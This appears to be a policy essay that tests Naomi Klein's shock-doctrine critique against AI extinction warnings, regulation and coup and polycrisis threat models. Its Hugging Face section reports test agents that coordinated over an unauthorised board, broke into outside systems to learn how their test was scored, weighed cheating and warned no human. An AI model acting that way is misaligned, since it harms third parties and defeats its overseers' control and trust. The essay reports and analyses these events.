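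Many of the signers had nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google that month to warn about AI, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe signed too. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Meta did not sign. Meta had as much reason as anyone to impress investors. Kayser-Bril's comparison with older industries also weakens the argument. Tobacco companies denied that their product killed people, and the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. If calling a product lethal were good marketing, somebody would probably have tried it before. It is at least as likely that some AI executives believe their warnings.

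The argument also depends on the warnings exaggerating what AI can do, because accurate warnings would hardly be deceptive. El Louadi tries to show this exaggeration in a November 2025 paper. The paper described current models as narrow, found no sign of "autonomous strategic awareness" and reported that human researchers had conceived every major advance in AI design. It added that serious alignment failures were falling by orders of magnitude each year.

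In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested broke into outside companies' systems, which makes it hard to maintain that models show no strategic behaviour or that serious failures are steadily disappearing. El Louadi concedes that the data stop in 2025 and don't rule out faster progress later.

One of the paper's figures was weak from the start, because gains on any exam shrink as scores approach 100%. The paper treats slower gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, as a sign of diminishing returns, with scores rising 16.1 points in 2021 and 3.6 in 2025.

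### Emergency as a claim to authority

O'Sullivan's main argument comes closest to the shock doctrine, though the essay doesn't cite Klein. O'Sullivan writes that AI companies make themselves look indispensable by warning of extinction, justify unlimited spending by racing to build the technology first, and claim a unique responsibility that puts them beyond democratic oversight. The story "manufactures urgency to justify the erosion of democratic control". Governments can use it too, by citing national security in a race with China as another reason to stop debating.

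Eric Schmidt came close to saying this openly in May 2023. The Nation quotes him telling NBC that AI companies should set the limits themselves because "there's no one in the government that can get it right". Klein had attacked his proposals for New York in 2020.

Safety advocates, however, mostly ask for more outside control of the companies, and so does O'Sullivan. O'Sullivan's essay suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements might limit the most dangerous research. Marcus made a similar proposal to the Senate for safety reviews. O'Sullivan and the safety advocates disagree about whether the danger is real and who should decide, but they disagree less about what to do than the essay implies.

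Fear of extinction has also not yet worked as a shock. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. In the two cases described here, nobody cut scrutiny short either. Congress had not created the agency Altman proposed by the end of 2025, and SB 1047 passed the legislature only after a public fight, after which the governor vetoed it.

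O'Sullivan is more convincing about the race to build AI than about the rules for it. The argument that "We must build it before someone worse does" uses the threat of catastrophe to justify speed, money and trust in a few companies, and it leaves little time for anybody to object. A public licence at least leaves room for debate, but it would still create a new government power, and Robert Higgs's ratchet is a reason to expect that power to outlast the fear that produced it.

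### Whether the speaker's motive matters

None of the four arguments shows that the warnings are false. A roofer who says a roof is about to collapse wants the job, but that does not determine whether the roof is rotten. Whether advanced AI could escape human control likewise depends on how the systems behave and how well people can control them, not on whether Altman's warning makes OpenAI richer.

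Critics of extinction warnings can also have commercial motives. The forum post on distraction lists Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, among those who made the distraction claim in 2023. He warned that speculative predictions might crowd out "proximate challenges". Meta opposed SB 1047 the next year, so it had a commercial reason to want less talk of catastrophe. The commercial interests of Meta and OpenAI don't show that Clegg or Altman was wrong.

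A speaker's motive matters more when listeners can't check the claim themselves. In 2023 hardly anyone outside the companies could examine their most advanced models, so much of the public had to take somebody's word for what the models might do. In that position, it is reasonable to give less weight to a speaker who gains from being believed and more to one who loses by it, as Hinton did by giving up a job at Google. An executive's warning deserves little weight by itself because, as Müller and Spielkamp explain, a company loses no money by warning about a distant superintelligence. Its profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't.

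SB 1047 tested whether AI companies that warned of extinction would accept legal obligations to reduce the risk. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, which is a reason to rely less on what their executives say about extinction, whether they warn of it or dismiss it. Their opposition is no reason to doubt Hinton or to ignore tests that outsiders can repeat. Altman's request for independent audits was sensible because an audit lets the public assess a model without relying on his word.

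### Safety researchers who fear concentrated power

Some people who worry about extinction also study corporate power, though critics often write as though they ignore it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that did the same work could remove that check, especially if their makers secretly built them to be loyal to one person or if only a few people had access to the strongest ones. Hadshar has also argued that power could concentrate without a coup, as inequality grows and people lose the ability to understand what is happening.

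*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) starts from the harms that critics accuse safety advocates of neglecting. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes a scenario in which no AI turns on humanity and no single actor comes to dominate the world. Instead, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and unemployment make one another worse until together they cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, which for Bales includes permanent dictatorship as well as extinction. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, and asks people who worry about an AI takeover to take extreme power concentration seriously too. If Bales is right, work on surveillance or disinformation is also work on existential risk, and the distraction claim is much weaker.

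This research makes licensing harder to defend, including for safety advocates. Restricting the most powerful AI to a few approved companies might keep it from terrorists and careless developers, but it would also create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. People also can't guard against a human takeover now and put off guarding against an AI takeover. A reader commenting on their post pointed out that a person who used AI to seize a country would have to trust the AI to do it, and would have few people left to stop it from taking the country for itself.

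## Klein's later argument and the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Klein has since revised the shock doctrine. In *The rise of end times fascism* (2025), a Guardian essay, she and the writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor argue that right-wing leaders and their rich allies no longer just take advantage of catastrophes but are "simultaneously provoking and planning for them". Klein and Taylor call this politics end times fascism because its leaders expect collapse and plan to survive it as an elite.

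### From using disasters to provoking them

The planning is easy to document. Investors such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen have backed a movement to build private cities with their own laws, and one, Próspera, exists on a Honduran island. In 2023 Donald Trump promised ten "freedom cities" on federal land, and after he returned to office the movement's lobbyists pressed him to deliver them. Thiel bought nearly 500 acres in New Zealand, but local authorities rejected his plans for a compound there. Mark Zuckerberg has a 5,000-square-foot underground shelter in Hawaii.

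The evidence for provoking is weaker. Klein and Taylor point to the fossil fuel, weapons, cryptocurrency and AI industries behind Trump's economic programme. They cite Eric Schmidt, who told Congress in April 2025 that AI's energy needs would triple within a few years and that fossil fuels would supply much of that energy. They also cite Elon Musk, who made his name partly by warning about climate change and AI and then helped Trump cut the agencies that regulate such risks.

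This is close to the strongest claim in The Shock Doctrine, that elites cause crises in order to use them, but the essay doesn't establish it. A billionaire with a bunker may only be insuring against a disaster he would rather avoid. Klein and Taylor do show that some people knowingly raise a risk because they profit from it, which is reckless. Klein seems to accept this limit. "I'm not saying this is a coherent agenda," she told Democracy Now! in May 2025, describing instead a set of overlapping stories with similar goals.

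The essay gives little support to the view that warnings about AI are a pretext. Klein and Taylor list "unregulated AI" among the real existential dangers, beside climate breakdown and nuclear war. They note that the people building AI express this fear most forcefully, but say nobody should dismiss it as paranoia. They write that the industry's leaders really dread government: "the apocalypse is not collapse; it's regulation". The opponents they share with AI safety advocates include Vice-President JD Vance, who complained of "handwringing about safety", and Thiel, who warns of an antichrist promising "peace and safety".

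Klein and Taylor are harsher about effective altruism and longtermism, two movements from which many safety advocates come. Effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to future generations. Klein and Taylor accuse both movements of neglecting redistribution and showing little interest in the causes of collapse. The second charge is unfair when it comes to AI, because safety advocates want to slow or regulate the technology they think could cause the collapse.

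Before India's 2026 AI summit, Klein gave an interview to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She described an economy resting on a "three-legged stool" of technology companies, fossil fuel companies and the state. She said AI gives gas producers a new market just as solar power becomes cheaper than gas, and governments give AI companies a market that businesses and consumers don't. In her account, governments are "marks" who buy faulty technology because they are afraid of being left behind, and fear of extinction plays no part.

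### The book and its reviewers

Klein and Taylor expanded the essay into a book, *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World*, in September 2026. In The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026), Taylor divides end times fascism into three groups:

- religious fundamentalists, who want to hasten Armageddon so that Jesus will return
- technology accelerationists, who are thrilled that "some sort of digital being might take over"
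- ethnonationalists, who see immigration as an existential threat and want to fortify the border and hoard resources

They are uneasy allies, joined by the belief that the world is going to ruin and that their own group will come through it.

AI companies belong to the second group. Klein's example is Sam Altman, who by her account promises a digital god and then a utopia, and thinks these justify the climate damage from data centres. As in her 2023 essay, she is attacking a promise. She barely mentions that Altman has also signed extinction warnings, and he fits the accelerationist label less well than Andreessen, who openly wants development without guardrails.

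Klein came closest to addressing the warnings when she and Taylor launched the book on Democracy Now! on 15 September. In a Substack note the next day, Klein (2026) repeated a "new theory" she had suggested on the show, that AI companies really had unleashed "a killer monster that has slipped their control". She identified the monster as a human, the president of the United States.

The joke uses the plot of the extinction warnings to make a point about political power, but it gives no reason to think that an AI system couldn't also escape its makers' control. The remark is hard to read as proof that Klein dismisses the risk, because she and Taylor had called unregulated AI an existential danger the year before.

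The Texas Observer's reviewer found the book bleak and unfocused. Lee (2026) writes in *Can We Survive Naomi Klein's Depiction of 'End Times Fascism'?* that the book ties its parts together less well than *The Shock Doctrine* did and never firmly connects the various groups to Trump and the state, so readers can't tell whom to resist. Lee thinks the section on AI supports the thesis best and the one on anti-immigrant movements is weaker. That seems right, because an AI company can both create a danger and profit from it, whereas a voter who fears immigration isn't causing a catastrophe.

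In *The end times will continue (until morale improves)*, a favourable review in the Oakland Review of Books, Pothast (2026) finds the same material hopeful. If the elite offers most people only a bunker they can't afford, most people are potential opponents. Pothast praises the interviews with organisers, including those resisting Musk's supercomputer in Memphis, and thinks the success of progressive candidates in the 2026 midterm elections supports the argument. But election results have many causes, so these can't show that voters were rejecting an apocalyptic ideology.

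### The shock doctrine in reverse

By October, Taylor was warning in Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026) that AI companies were financing one another with "circular" debt and that the building boom could end in a crash like the one in 2008. If it did, Taylor said, "Naomi and I think we need to use this moment" to demand a transformation of public services, as Americans had during the New Deal.

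Klein and Taylor have a plan ready for a crisis that is still only a forecast, much as Milton Friedman advised. Klein was already calling for better public services in 2020, when she criticised Schmidt for having his own plans ready. Her defence has to be consent, since she and Taylor are announcing the plan on television before any crash, and a new New Deal would have to pass through Congress. That defence is reasonable, but a safety advocate who publishes a bill and asks a legislature to vote on it can make it equally well.

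Klein named the idea on 13 November, ten days after the midterms, in a post called *The Shock Doctrine in Reverse* (2026). She circulated a passage from it about an obstacle, in which she wrote that Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had taken donations from technology companies, including the military contractors Palantir and Anduril. She added that all five Democrats he had chosen to write the party's AI policy had received outsized support from AI investors, executives and campaign groups. If so, the opposition party might be as dependent on the industry as the government is when a crash happens.

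### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on computers that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

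*The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer built on METR's data, reports that at least twenty agents wrote, as they worked, about whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three wrote about whether to warn a human, but METR found no sign that any agent tried to. The data cover 1,206 of the thousands of agents that OpenAI tested.

Critics saw the incident as a badly run test. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that the agents followed a logical path to an outside server. Higgins blames the panic on journalists who repeated the industry's account of how powerful its products are. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attack reached four accounts and that security researchers called it noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

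Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, had made a more general version of this criticism in 2025. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced the established methods of safety engineering with vague ones of their own. They write that these groups have taken over the public's decisions about acceptable danger by invoking an arms race and speculative existential risks. By the standards of safety engineering, OpenAI should have had to show that its container worked before using it.

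The critics are right about the negligence. OpenAI conceded that some early signs should have brought a faster response, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026), and researchers traced the signs back two months. But negligence doesn't make the agents' behaviour less worrying. Safety advocates have been warning about systems that pursue their goals by means their makers never approved, and agents that follow a logical path to an unauthorised server are doing exactly that. It matters little that the technique was old, because hundreds of agents used it together without anyone telling them to.

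LASST, an AI safety group, also sued OpenAI over the negligence, Sunil (2026) reports in *OpenAI sued over AI agents' alleged hack of Hugging Face*. The lawsuit makes it less plausible that the break-in was an advertisement, because it came from the people supposedly spreading the company's message.

The incident changes the answer to the first of the five questions drawn from Klein's earlier cases, whether the crisis was real. Until then the public had mostly had forecasts to judge, but now it had an event whose records an outside group had examined. The incident doesn't show that AI could kill everyone, since the agents were trying to find out how a test was marked, and people stopped them.

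### Four responses

OpenAI twice paused some of its work. Axios reported a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

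The crisis was real and the pauses delayed OpenAI's work, so they are a poor example of profiteering. But because the pauses were voluntary, they limited the models without taking any power away from the company. OpenAI decided when to stop and what would count as safe enough to start again, and nobody outside the company had a say in either decision.

New York's RAISE Act puts some of those decisions into law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. The shock doctrine fits the act badly, because nobody stunned the public into accepting it. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, more than a year before the break-in, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after months of lobbying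 and amendment.

The act slightly limits the companies' power. Its revenue threshold exempts small competitors, which makes it a weak tool for regulatory capture. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The developers also write their own safety plans. The public mainly gains information, which it lacked during the two months when warning signs were building at OpenAI.

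Public Citizen, a consumer group with a long record of fighting corporate power, and other nonprofits asked for far more in November 2026. They want a California court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month. Their suit relies on state law against unfair business practices and quotes the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

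If those warnings were a bid for power, the lawsuit was a bad result. A halt would bar the companies from building their next product, and the plaintiffs are the kind of people who usually complain that talk of extinction serves the industry. A halt might still have awkward effects, since the companies would keep their existing models while developers outside the suit could catch up with them. Scrutiny is also a fair concern, because a judge would be settling a question that most people would expect a legislature to decide. But courts hear both sides in public and allow appeals, so the companies will have ample chance to object.

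The federal push against state AI laws fits the shock doctrine much better. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules, citing competition with China. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, and supporters argued that a patchwork of rules would make America lose the AI race. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening some states' broadband funding.

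The fifth question is whether the policy would have failed without the crisis, and here the answer is unusually clear for a new technology. Senators voted the policy down, and the president then pursued much of it without them. The emergency was a forecast about China, as it was for Schmidt in 2020, and the companies that would face fewer rules benefit. Competition with China is real, and some people defend a single national standard in good faith. An order can't repeal a state's law by itself, and New York kept preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Still, this is the only one of the four responses that clearly adds to the companies' power, and its supporters justified it by citing the danger of moving too slowly.

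### Keeping the strongest models inside

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than any they sold, and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

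Withholding a model could be the prudent choice. A public release gives criminals as well as customers access to the model, and the company can't undo what they do with it. Withholding it also loses the company sales, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings are advertising.

But a company that can't sell a model can still use it, for instance to do research, write software or design the next model. Its lead could then grow without the public seeing it. This is the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. The arrangement could be dangerous even if the company wasn't planning a coup, and honest and dishonest managers would have the same reason for secrecy.

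Internal use isn't reliably safe either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, without a customer releasing them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

Critics of corporate power can't simply demand that the models be released, because the public would bear the harm if the staff are right. But withholding them would leave a handful of executives in charge of the most capable AI in existence, so safety advocates have cause for concern too. Both groups have reason to want outsiders placed in the companies with the authority to see what the models are doing and who is giving them orders. California has made a small start with SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of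 their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public can't read those summaries.

The employees who want training to stop would avoid part of the dilemma, because a model that nobody trains can't escape or serve a few owners. They would still have to decide what to do with the two companies' existing models.
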